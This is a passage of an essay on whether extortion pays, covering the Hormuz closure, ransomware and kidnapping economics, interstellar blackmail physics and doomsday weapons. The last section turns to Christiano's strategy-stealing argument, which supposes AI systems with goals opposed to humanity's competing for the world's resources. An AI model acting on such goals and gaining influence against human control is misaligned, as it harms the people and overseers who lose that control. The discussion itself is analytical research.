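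Visible traffic in early December was 6 percent of its prewar level, or about eight ships a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). This count overstates the closure because it includes only ships that broadcast their position. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reported in September that tankers were still carrying oil out with their transponders off. In October, oil shipments through the strait were about 82 percent of their prewar level, partly because smaller tankers were shuttling crude to larger ones waiting outside. Attacks continued, with 33 in November. In early December, the oil analyst Rory Johnston estimated the flow at 10 to 12 million barrels a day, compared with about 20 million in 2025.

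The oil that does leave the Gulf has been expensive to ship. In October the data firm Kpler estimated that shipping Gulf crude to China cost about $37 a barrel, or roughly $75 million for a supertanker carrying two million barrels. Oil itself peaked at $126 a barrel in the spring and passed $100 again in October. By early May, European Union countries had paid an extra €30 billion for fuel imports.

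Very little of this went to Iran. It did start charging ships for passage, and one reportedly paid $2 million. Shipowners have no sea route around Hormuz, so Iran can in principle charge more than the Houthis can. If half the prewar traffic had paid $2 million a ship, Iran would have collected about $50 billion a year. But most owners stayed away, and in April the United States announced that its navy would intercept any ship that had paid. This was a rough version of Schelling's idea of making ransoms impossible to pay, and the victims bore the cost.

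Iran's demands changed as the war went on. A retaliator would demand an end to the attacks on it and to the American blockade of its ports, as Iran did. Iran's demands for tolls and for the lifting of sanctions that predate the war are closer to extortion, because meeting them would leave it better off than before the war.

Iran briefly got some of this. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war and both blockades, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil exports. It is hard to say how much the closed strait contributed, since Iran had also been firing missiles at Israel and at American bases. The relief lasted about three weeks. Iran announced another closure within days because Israel was still bombing Lebanon, and after more attacks on ships in July the United States restored the sanctions and then the blockade. Trump rejected a new Iranian plan in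 September. In November Iran offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States lifted sanctions and released frozen assets, but a month later the strait was still dangerous and the blockade was still in place.

Retaliation has taken away much of what Iran gained at first. Its oil revenue rose in the early months because prices were high and its tankers could still use the strait. The blockade then targeted Iran's own exports, and American aircraft repeatedly bombed missile sites and boats along its coast. Exporters elsewhere gained the most. By early May the United States had earned about $50 billion more from fuel exports than a year earlier, and Russia over $15 billion more.

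### What unfinished wars can settle

A peace agreement could still change these results. If Ukraine gave up the rest of Donetsk after another winter without heat, or if Iran won permanent relief from sanctions, the years of bombardment might look worthwhile. Historians would then argue about how much the bombardment contributed, as they still do about Japan's surrender in 1945.

Victims and attackers are also still adapting. By 2025 Ukraine was building interceptor drones cheaper than the drones they destroy, and within eight months of the first closure of Hormuz, Gulf exporters had found ways to move most of their oil. But Russia changed how its missiles fly, and Iran responded to the American escorts by attacking more often and farther from the strait. Nobody can tell from three or four years of fighting how much protection will cost in the long run.

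None of these attackers gets most of its income from threats, either. Russia and Iran sell oil, and the Houthis tax the territory they rule. They can keep bombarding others at a loss for years for the sake of land, ideology or survival, so the length of a campaign is poor evidence that it pays. An agent that had to cover its costs from concessions alone would have gone broke on Russia's returns so far, but it might have done well on the Houthis' reported shipping fees.

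## Ransomware and kidnapping: extortion without conquest

Unlike Russia or Iran, ransomware gangs and professional kidnappers must cover most of their costs from ransoms. Both trades have many victims and competing extortionists, so researchers can watch people take up extortion, copy each other and abandon it.

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Many attackers also copy the files and demand money for not publishing them, and some now skip the encryption and only threaten to publish. A factory's production records are worth almost nothing to people who cannot run the factory, but losing them can stop the owner's work for weeks. A kidnapper takes a person by force but usually has little use for the hostage except to sell them back.

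Hackers who can reach something they can use directly may earn more by stealing it than by demanding a ransom. North Korea's 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit brought in more than all the ransomware payments investigators have traced for that year.

### How many victims pay

The main government figures come from FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, collects American financial firms' reports of suspicious transactions. Its totals miss unreported payments and include some that victims attempted but never completed. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives 2025 figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's estimates of the share of victims who paid in earlier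 years.

| Year | FinCEN total | Chainalysis total | Share of victims who paid (Chainalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nearly $1.2 billion | – | – |
| 2022 | About $620 million | – | 79% |
| 2023 | About $1.1 billion | – | 72% |
| 2024 | $734 million | $892 million | 64% |
| 2025 | – | $820 million | 28% |

The 2021 figure is from Orrick's *FinCEN reports significant increase in ransomware-related BSA filings in 2021* (2022). The 2022 figure is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77 percent in 2023, but FinCEN's three-year total of $2.1 billion implies only about $300 million for 2022. Chainalysis expects its 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, so the attackers' income was probably flat that year.

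The fall from 64 to 28 percent in one year is suspiciously steep. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* cites Arete, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, as saying that several gangs had relisted old victims or claimed other gangs' victims as their own. If the estimate depends on how many victims the gangs claim, these false claims would lower it.

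Coveware, another incident-response firm, found a longer decline among its own cases. The share of victims who paid fell from about 85 percent in 2019 (Briefly, *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*) to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Coveware, *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet*, 2025). A year later, nearly 80 percent of incidents ended without a payment (Coveware, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026).

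Estimates of how many ransomware victims pay differ widely. *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (SC Media, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 54 percent of victims worldwide paid. But Verizon found that 69 percent refused, according to *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026).

Part of the disagreement may come from counting different victims. Coveware includes cases where the attackers only copied data, in which victims pay less often. Its clients also have expert help restoring their systems. Refusing to pay has clearly become common among victims with good advice, but it is less certain that other victims have changed as much.

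### Backups and police

A backup lets the owner restore files from another copy if attackers break in and encrypt the working ones, so refusing to pay the ransom does less harm.

Tom Meurs and colleagues studied 481 ransomware attacks using data from the Dutch police and an incident-response firm. University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware* reports that organizations with usable backups were 27 times less likely to pay. Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* found a smaller difference in a survey, where victims whose backups the attackers had damaged were almost twice as likely to pay as other victims. Their median ransom demand was also higher, at $2.3 million instead of $1 million. These differences may partly reflect weaker security in general among victims with damaged backups.

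Files, unlike cities, are easy to protect with backups, because a copy costs little and works as well as the original. But a backup doesn't prevent the interruption while the owner repairs the computer systems. A 2025 attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, did about $2.5 billion of damage, three times the total payments to ransomware attackers that Chainalysis traced that year.

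Ransomware gangs responded to better backups by stealing data as well as encrypting it, since a backup cannot prevent the publication of stolen files. Among victims in the Dutch cases who paid, those whose data had been stolen paid about 5.5 times as much on average as those whose data had not.

Police action also seems to have reduced payments. FinCEN notes that payments fell after American authorities disrupted the gang ALPHV in December 2023 and, with British authorities, disrupted LockBit in February 2024. Meurs found that nearly half of the gangs targeted by the Dutch police stopped operating. The rest usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims afterwards, Computer Weekly reports. But gangs can return. LockBit listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, making it the fourth most active gang in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*.

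### Why criminals try to keep their word

A ransomware victim has no reason to buy a decryption key from an attacker who will take the money and disappear. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models this problem and finds that victims never pay if attackers have no reputation at stake. If victims can reliably learn how attackers treated earlier victims, an attacker restores the files as long as its reputation is worth more than the effort of restoring them, and victims pay if the ransom is less than the files are worth to them. A trustworthy public record of which criminals keep their promises would therefore make extortion more profitable.

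Ransomware gangs have built reputations for keeping their word by keeping the same name, answering victims' questions and unlocking a few files as proof. These methods work fairly well when a gang sells decryption keys, because the victim can see whether the files open and then needs nothing more from the gang. They work badly when it sells a promise not to publish stolen data, because the data is easy to copy and the victim can never check that every copy has been deleted.

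When police seized LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who paid, despite promising to delete it. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many professionals had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. After someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, a second criminal group turned out to have samples of them. Later that year, leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret.

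A gang that expects to close soon has even less reason to keep its word. In early 2024, a few months after the police operation against it, ALPHV received $22 million from Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. Its leaders apparently kept all the money and vanished. The partner who had carried out the attack said that they had cheated him and that he still had the data. Another gang soon demanded a second ransom. Police can thus weaken the assurance that paying will work, even for victims of gangs they never reach, by shortening the time criminals expect to stay in business.

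The gang CL0P has repeatedly stolen data from many organizations at once by exploiting weaknesses in software they all used. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many of those organizations paid.

| Software and year of attack | Organizations affected | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
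| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Very few |

The decline did not hurt CL0P at first. If 2.5 percent of the MOVEit victims paid, that was 50 to 75 organizations, probably more than in either earlier attack. But attacking more organizations could not make up for a payment rate near zero. The Oracle data were sensitive, and victims often could not tell what had been stolen. Such a theft would have led many victims to pay in 2021. Coveware thinks the Oracle victims refused because organizations had learned that paying does not prevent lawsuits, guarantee the attackers' silence or remove the duty to report the theft.

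Some victims still pay large sums to keep stolen data from being published. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 percent of Coveware's cases that involved data theft alone ended in payment, a record low, but a few large payments pushed the average ransom up to $1.9 million. Many of the large payments came from law firms, whose business depends on keeping clients' secrets. Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption, where victims can check whether they got what they paid for.

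### Banning payment

A ban on ransom payments could remove each victim's temptation to pay and leave it to others to refuse. North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and would require other companies to notify it before paying. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN analysis shows scope of ransomware problem* (2025) mentions a proposed American law to block large ransom payments by financial institutions. Australia instead requires larger companies to report their payments.

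About forty governments in the Counter Ransomware Initiative pledged in 2023 not to pay ransoms themselves. The group met quietly in Singapore in October 2026. In *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, Pérez-Alonso (2026) questions whether it still has momentum.

The main objection to a ban on ransom payments is that it punishes the victim. A hospital without usable backups might have to choose between breaking the law and turning patients away, and a small company might go bankrupt. Victims might also pay in secret, which would deprive the police of information. An FBI official told the US Senate in 2021 that criminals could then blackmail a company for having paid illegally.

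A ban also helps only if attackers expect victims to obey it. In 2024 a gang stole data from Florida's health department despite the state's ban, and published it when no payment came. Attackers can afford many such failures. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, while the median ransom in 2025 was nearly $60,000. By the break-even rule from the evolutionary models, an attacker with no other costs would need fewer than one victim in a hundred to pay. Gangs also pay for labor, software and money laundering, which raises that share, but a ban that half of victims ignored would probably not put them out of business.

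Italy tried something close to Schelling's idea of making ransoms impossible to pay. A 1991 law required prosecutors to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family. Kidnapping for ransom became rare during the 1990s, but it had been declining since a peak of 75 cases in 1977. Some families also hid kidnappings from the police so they could still pay.

### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

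*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tests whether terrorists kidnap more people from countries that make concessions. The study divided countries into three groups by how often they conceded, and used a statistical model that detects when the rate of kidnapping changes. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26 to 57 percent.

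The United States refuses to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers, yet it has had more victims than any other country, with 84 since 2001. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Todd Sandler argues that terrorists target Americans for publicity and would have taken more if the United States had paid. That may be true, but kidnapping rates also depend on how many people from each country travel to dangerous places, and many kidnappings and ransoms remain secret.

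Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, doubts that the policy deters much. In the 1970s, researchers at the American think tank RAND found little connection between a government's policy on concessions and later kidnappings. Some kidnappers do not know about the policy or, with reason, do not believe it. American families and companies have often paid ransoms, and in the 1980s the US government secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Jenkins concludes that kidnappings decline mainly when police catch the kidnappers and destroy their gangs.

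Many terrorists also want something other than money. *Four Myths About Ransoms* points out that their first demands are usually political, and that the Islamic State asked for €100 million for the American journalist James Foley but apparently had little interest in getting it. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019) examined 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries and found that concessions had a nonlinear effect on later terrorism, so a single average may be misleading.

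Hostages have fared much worse when their governments refused to pay ransoms. New America, a research group in Washington, reported in 2017 that jihadist groups had freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries but only 25 percent of their American hostages. Several European governments had paid ransoms, though they generally denied it.

If a government that pays ransoms loses 19 of every 100 hostages and one that refuses loses 75, refusal reduces the number lost only if it prevents more than about three quarters of kidnappings. The estimate by Brandt and colleagues for 2001 to 2013 implies that it prevents only 39 to 47 percent. This rough comparison is unfair to refusal in some ways. It counts hostages who escaped or were rescued by soldiers as lost, and the Islamic State might have killed some Americans for publicity whatever their government offered. It also leaves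 out people killed in attacks that ransoms could fund. The New York Times calculated in 2014 that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008.

### How insurers keep ransoms low

Kidnap insurers have largely kept insurance from raising ransoms, even though an insured victim no longer bears the whole loss. A small group of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market handles most of the business, and when one of them overpays, it encourages kidnappers to ask the others for more.

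Anja Shortland, a political economist, describes kidnap insurers' methods in her book *Kidnap* (2019). An insurer reimburses the ransom only after it is paid, so the family or employer must first raise the cash, which limits what they can offer. Policies are secret because kidnappers who knew of one would hold out for more. An adviser helps the family start with a low offer and make each increase smaller than the last, until the kidnappers believe there is no more money. Paying a large ransom quickly would free the hostage sooner but raise the ransom for the next one.

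The advisers also have experience that a family lacks. In the foreword to Jenkins's paper, John Parachini of RAND writes that in the 1990s, when Jenkins worked at the security company Kroll, its team responded to a new kidnapping every two weeks on average. The system limits each ransom without trying to end kidnapping for ransom, and kidnappers who bargain with such advisers get a fairly predictable sum and have a reason to return the hostage alive.

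In ransomware, insurance seems to have the opposite effect and raise payments. Among victims in the Dutch study who paid a ransom, the insured paid 2.8 times as much on average as the uninsured. Attackers inside a company's network may find its insurance policy and learn how much it covers. An insurer that also covers lost business may prefer paying a ransom quickly to covering weeks of interruption, whereas a kidnap insurer can usually wait. Companies with more to lose may also be more likely to buy insurance, which could explain part of the difference.

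### Earnings and the number of extorters

If selection acts on extortion as the evolutionary models suggest, people should take it up when it pays well and quit when it stops paying. Somali piracy followed this pattern. Pirates could do little with a captured tanker except sell it and its crew back to the owner, and by 2011 the average ransom was about $5 million. The International Maritime Bureau counted 111 attacks by Somali pirates in 2008 and 237 in 2011. Shipowners then hired armed guards, and foreign navies patrolled the area more effectively. By 2013 there were only 15 attacks. Pirates gave up because they could no longer capture enough ships, even though owners of captured ships were still paying ransoms.

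In 2025 the number of victims claimed by ransomware gangs rose by half while traced payments fell by 8 percent, so the gangs earned almost 40 percent less for each victim they claimed. Payments had peaked in 2023, but attacks continued to increase. The gangs' websites listed 2,122 new victims in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 977 two years earlier. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that activity reached new highs that summer and that the number of attackers was still growing.

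The lists exaggerate the growth, though, because gangs mostly list victims who have not paid. By Chainalysis's figures, the share who refused doubled from 36 to 72 percent in 2025, which could explain the whole rise in claimed victims without any more attacks. FinCEN, which counts incidents directly, recorded 1,512 in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024. The number of gangs is also a poor measure of the number of criminals. Some analysts count as many as 85 active gangs, but many of these appeared after police broke up larger ones.

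Even if more people are entering the trade, selection could explain it. Newcomers compare what they will earn after costs with their other opportunities, and access to victims has become much cheaper. Someone with few good jobs available may find one large ransom a year attractive even if nearly every victim refuses to pay. Some criminals also earn a steady income by renting ransomware to others, so they can profit even from beginners who never collect a ransom.

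Extortion gangs copy methods that seem to work, but often too late to profit from them. Other gangs imitated CL0P's mass thefts in 2024 and 2025, after most victims had learned to refuse to pay, and earned little. The gang Akira did better by attacking many medium-sized companies and demanding less, and its victims paid more often than average. This fits the models in which small demands do best. Akira accounted for 34 percent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was no longer among the leading gangs, none of which had more than 6 percent.

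All these extorters operate in places with police, so their earnings are an uncertain guide to what extorters would earn without police. Police make extortion less profitable by arresting people, seizing money and forcing gangs to change their names, which ruins their reputations. Extorters that nobody could arrest might keep one name for decades and become much better at keeping promises. But they would also face victims who could retaliate. A company cannot legally attack a gang's computers and usually doesn't know who the gang's members are, whereas a state or other large agent that made open threats would be easier to find and would have more to lose.

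Ransomware gangs already escape the police to some extent, because Russia rarely pursues those that attack only foreigners. The Sicilian Mafia shows what extortionists can achieve when the state is weak where their victims live. An Italian shopkeepers' association estimated in the 2000s that about 80 percent of businesses in Palermo paid the Mafia for protection. Most paid regularly, in amounts that let them stay open. But the Mafia had men in every neighborhood to watch its victims and keep rivals away, so its power over Palermo was closer to conquest than anything a ransomware gang can achieve from another country.

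## Physical estimates: how cheap destruction could become

Extortion today depends on current weapons and defenses. In the very long run, the resources needed to destroy or protect something may depend mostly on physics. MacAskill's suggestion that the first owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely also depends mostly on physics.

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, analyzes a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Millidge is an AI researcher and stresses that he is not a physicist. He assumes that each galaxy is controlled by a single civilization that has invented everything worth inventing and can use the energy of all its stars, and that nothing travels faster than light. He concludes that an attacker would use far more resources than a prepared defender, and more than it could gain by colonizing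 whatever was left.

### Fleets and projectiles

Only an invasion fleet could take and hold anything, and it has to stop when it arrives. It must carry fuel for braking and accelerate that fuel along with the ships. Even a rocket whose exhaust was pure light would need more than 3 kilograms of fuel to stop each kilogram of ship from 90 percent of the speed of light. Braking would take thousands of years, with the bright exhaust pointing at the defender. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against the thin gas between stars, would save fuel but would also glow.

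Ships that survived would face a civilization with all its factories close by, while their own supplies would be millions of years away. Millidge therefore expects invaders to arrive only after a long bombardment, as small self-replicating machines that settle among the ruins.

Projectiles don't have to stop, and at 90 percent of the speed of light, each kilogram carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases. A projectile can also search for targets as it approaches and steer toward them. But light from the launch would reach the defender more than 250,000 years before the projectile did, and the defender only has to make it miss. Moving it 100 kilometers off course takes a sideways push of 25 meters per second if applied 4,000 seconds before impact, or about 3 millimeters per second if applied a year before.

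*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of the essay, objects that giving a billion-kilogram projectile the larger push would take about 10^20 joules. That is about two months of humanity's current energy use, but only about a millionth of the energy the attacker put into the projectile.

The defender has to notice the projectile early, because it follows close behind the light that reveals it. A defender who first sees it one light-hour away has less than seven minutes before impact. To get a year's warning, the defender has to detect it about nine light-years away. Millidge thinks a mature civilization could place sensors that far out and much farther.

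In *Colder Wars*, Gwern is more pessimistic about defense. An asteroid could carry lasers and fire on whatever the defender sent to deflect it. Even if the defender won every exchange, the attack would succeed as long as the asteroid survived until impact. Gwern admits it is unclear which side would have the advantage.

### Lasers and the price of hiding

A laser beam gives no warning because nothing travels faster than light. Millidge imagines a whole galaxy's lasers putting 10^35 watts on a spot a few hundred kilometers across. Breaking up the Earth takes about 10^32 joules, so the beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge's figure is 10 microseconds, which is a hundred times too short. Rob Wiblin, who retold the analysis in 2026 for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gives "a few microseconds". Even with the corrected figure, the Earth would be destroyed almost instantly.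 More importantly, the entire output of one star like the Sun could break up the Earth in about three days, so an attacker that could aim well enough could threaten a planet with a single star's output.

Millidge also underestimates how large the laser array would have to be, suggesting a width of thousands of kilometers. Light spreads out as it travels, and Millidge calculates that a telescope would have to be 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out something one kilometer across in Andromeda. The same limit applies to lasers, so hitting a spot 300 kilometers across would take an array about a third as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The beam from Millidge's array would be millions of kilometers wide on arrival, though at 10^35 watts it would still break up the Earth within minutes.

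Aiming is the harder problem. The attacker sees where things were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a habitat that changes course at random is too unpredictable. In five million years, a change in velocity of one meter per second, a slow walking pace, moves a habitat about a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

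That would not be enough against the full beam. If the attacker widened it to cover everywhere the habitat could be, the light would still be about a thousand times as strong as sunlight on Earth. If the habitat changed its velocity by 100 meters per second, the attacker would have to spread the same power over an area ten thousand times larger, reducing the light to about a tenth the strength of sunlight on Earth. Habitats also have to leave their stars, because a beam covering everything inside Neptune's orbit would be about a million times as strong as sunlight on Earth, and changing orbits within that region would not avoid it.

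Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilization to extract the hydrogen from its stars and distribute it as fuel among billions of wandering habitats. Any single strike would then destroy very little of the civilization. People already use dispersal on a small scale. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit toward defense.

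However, wandering habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors built around a star, and a computer spread over a large volume runs more slowly than a compact one because its parts take longer to exchange signals. A civilization can't avoid these drawbacks by waiting to disperse until it is attacked, because the first sign of the attack is the beam itself.

### Whether blackmail would pay

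Millidge compares the resources a war would consume with the value of colonizing the loser's galaxy, and explicitly leaves out diplomacy. The analysis therefore shows that conquest would be unprofitable, but not that blackmail would be. A successful threat uses almost none of the extorter's resources, especially if its lasers have peaceful uses such as sending power between stars. The victim could meet the demand by beaming energy back, with very little lost on the way. It could also keep its galaxy and use part of it as the extorter wished. Wiblin remarks that an attacker who wanted to stop another civilization from doing something might need far fewer resources to do so by negotiation or trade.

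The output a civilization would lose by dispersing limits what an extorter could demand from it. Suppose dispersing would permanently reduce its output by 10 percent and make it completely safe. It would then disperse rather than pay more than 10 percent. If bombardment would still destroy another 2 percent after it dispersed, it might pay up to 12 percent. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 10 percent is the output of ten billion stars, so extortion could be very profitable even though an effective defense exists. A civilization that has already dispersed has less to fear, but it has lost that output without any extorter gaining it.

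Distance makes such a bargain awkward. If an extorter in Andromeda sends a demand, waits for the answer and then fires, the victim has at least five million years to disperse between hearing the demand and the beam arriving. The extorter could prevent this by firing just after it sends the demand, but then it can't call the beam back if the victim agrees, so the victim has no reason to agree. Both civilizations might also commit themselves to incompatible positions before either hears from the other, like Schelling's negotiators who bargain by letter.

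Projectiles could partly solve this problem. Gwern suggests that a star system could deter attacks by constantly sending heavy objects toward a rival on courses that miss, and redirecting them if the rival attacked. An extorter could do the same with projectiles that checked, as they approached, whether the victim had complied. The decision would then be made near the victim, so no message would have to cross between galaxies. But the victim would have a long time to find the projectiles and push them away.

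Young civilizations are much more exposed, because everything they have is on a few planets with predictable orbits. But an extorter in Andromeda would not see today's cities for another 2.5 million years, and Wiblin thinks people could almost certainly have backup settlements on random orbits within a thousand years. The danger is greater from anyone who is much closer or who attacks living planets before they develop civilizations.

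Millidge points out that signs of life on Earth have been visible from far away for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody has destroyed Earth in that time, which is some evidence against a nearby civilization that exterminates others. It is weaker evidence against extorters, who would have gained nothing by threatening a planet where no one could understand the threat and comply.

### Threats within one star system

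Millidge thinks attack and defense would be much more evenly matched between neighboring stars, with only a small advantage for defense. Within one star system, distances are also short enough for bargaining. A message from the Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, reaches Earth in roughly four to eight hours, so an extorter there could make a demand and get an answer within a day.

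In *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy*, Millidge (2017) imagines a fully settled solar system. Planets would be "a deathtrap" because they are easy to see and can't move out of the way. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was only about 10 kilometers across. Most of the wealth would be near the Sun, while small groups would live far out in scattered habitats that were hard to find. The outer groups could threaten the inner ones and collect tribute, perhaps as energy, which they would want because sunlight at 40 times the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1,600 times weaker than at Earth.

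They could do this without any hope of conquest. A fleet sent to occupy the inner settlements would be visible while it braked, and the defenders could scatter debris in its path. A rock doesn't need to brake, because it only has to hit its target. The sender could also withdraw the threat. At 30 kilometers per second, the rock would take about six years to fall from that distance, and if it had a small engine it could turn aside once the victim paid.

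The inner settlements would have the same six years to push the rock away, and far more energy to do it. They could also retaliate if they knew who had sent it. Gwern thinks they might not know, because an attacker could use a rock from the victim's own outskirts or one stolen from a third party. Anonymity would help an attacker who only wanted to destroy. An extorter who wants energy has to tell the victim where to send it, but one who only wants others to stay out of some region could remain anonymous.

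Millidge nevertheless considered such wars unlikely, because both sides could ruin each other and unclaimed material would be plentiful for centuries. Until that material ran out, extortion would also be less tempting, since mining an unclaimed asteroid is safer than threatening a neighbor.

### Hazards that spread

Dispersal protects against weapons that hit one place at a time. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that other hazards could spread from one settlement to the next and destroy a civilization of any size. Self-replicating weapons could build copies of themselves wherever they found material. Strange matter, which is hypothetical, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. Vacuum decay would change the laws of physics.

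If such hazards are real, more settlements mean more places where a disaster can start. Suppose each of 100 billion star systems has a one in 100 billion chance per century of starting one. The chance that at least one does is then about 63 percent per century. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, makes the same argument about risks that nobody can defend against.

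Self-replicating weapons are probably the easiest of these to stop. Lukas, replying to the original essay, expects that an advanced civilization could watch for them and destroy them before they became too strong. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a follow-up by the original essay's writer, partly agrees, but warns that the weapons might first grow powerful in uninhabited space. It also leans toward defense having the advantage in space, and puts the probability that any hazard could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day".

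Vacuum decay is the hardest to dismiss, because no defense against it is known. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the present state of the universe to a boulder resting in a valley, with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. If a small region crossed to the deeper valley, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The physicists surveyed in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) disagreed about whether this is possible and whether anyone could cause it. *Destroying the universe* estimates a 70 percent chance that the deeper valley exists, but argues that the change is probably impossible to trigger deliberately.

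Even vacuum decay might not reach everyone. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach.

*Vacuum Decay*, a discussion of the survey, mentions that somebody might develop the ability to cause vacuum decay "as a threat to gain supremacy". If Alice could destroy everything she and a richer Bob own, Nash's rule would divide it equally between them, just as it does when each can ruin the other. A device that destroys everything is therefore most valuable to somebody who owns little, and if only Bob had it, he would gain nothing by threatening to use it. But the rule assumes that the threat is binding, and Alice would have to convince Bob that she would use the device, and die herself, if he refused her demand.

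### Weapons that nobody can aim or withhold

Destruction on Earth could also become much cheaper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, nihilists, extortionists and people seeking revenge destroy many cities, and the survivors abandon the rest. Governments confiscate glass and spy on everyone. Even if only one person in ten million were willing to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would have 800 such people.

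Extorters would probably do badly in this world, even though each could choose a target and hold back if the target paid. Paying one of them would make a city almost no safer, because it would still be exposed to the other 799, some of whom would not want money at all.

Bostrom also considers a world where five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one small bomb. Most cities might survive, though well-funded terrorist groups would be more dangerous. Extorters might do better in this second world, because so few groups would have a bomb that paying one of them could make a city noticeably safer. Extortion can therefore stop being profitable if destruction becomes too easy.

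In a third version, the same five people could make an engineered pathogen that killed billions after a single release. Bostrom expects that someone would probably use it and destroy civilization within a few years. But a contagious disease would be a poor tool for extracting concessions. The threatener couldn't confine it to those who refused, so it would also kill people who had complied, and probably the threatener's own side. The threatener also couldn't stop it if the victims gave in after the release. And because an uncontrollable epidemic can't be inflicted in stages, the threatener couldn't start small to prove that the threat was serious.

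Everyone in danger would also have a reason to help find the threatener. Even if they couldn't, threatening them all together gives the threatener little bargaining power. Alice had the same problem when a single button ruined all ten of her victims.

Such a weapon may be more useful for a doomsday threat, in which its owner warns that attacking them will bring disaster on everyone. Other countries comply by not attacking, so the owner doesn't have to aim the weapon at particular victims or collect anything from them. The threat is also easier to believe, because a ruler about to lose everything has less reason to hold back than one whose demand for money has failed. *Vacuum Decay* gives the example of Project Sundial, the physicist Edward Teller's Cold War plan for an enormous hydrogen bomb, which the United States never built.

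Even a doomsday threat is dangerous to make if others can destroy the weapon first. Bostrom describes the widespread view that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have struck first out of fear. The owner of a doomsday weapon could remove the incentive to strike first by making the weapon go off automatically after an attack, but then a false alarm could set it off.

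## Arguments about which values lose if threats pay

If extortion moves resources toward whoever is best at it, values that make people bad at extortion will lose influence. Some writers on the long-term future worry that good values do this. The optimistic reply is that values should make little difference to how well people extort, because anyone can use whatever methods work, whatever their values.

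### Copying a rival's methods

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examines an optimistic argument by Jessica Taylor. He supposes that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and that AI systems with opposing goals control 1 percent. Taylor had argued that the humans should expect to keep their 99 percent. If they are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems, and every group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then all 100 parties are in the same position and each should end up with a hundredth of the total.

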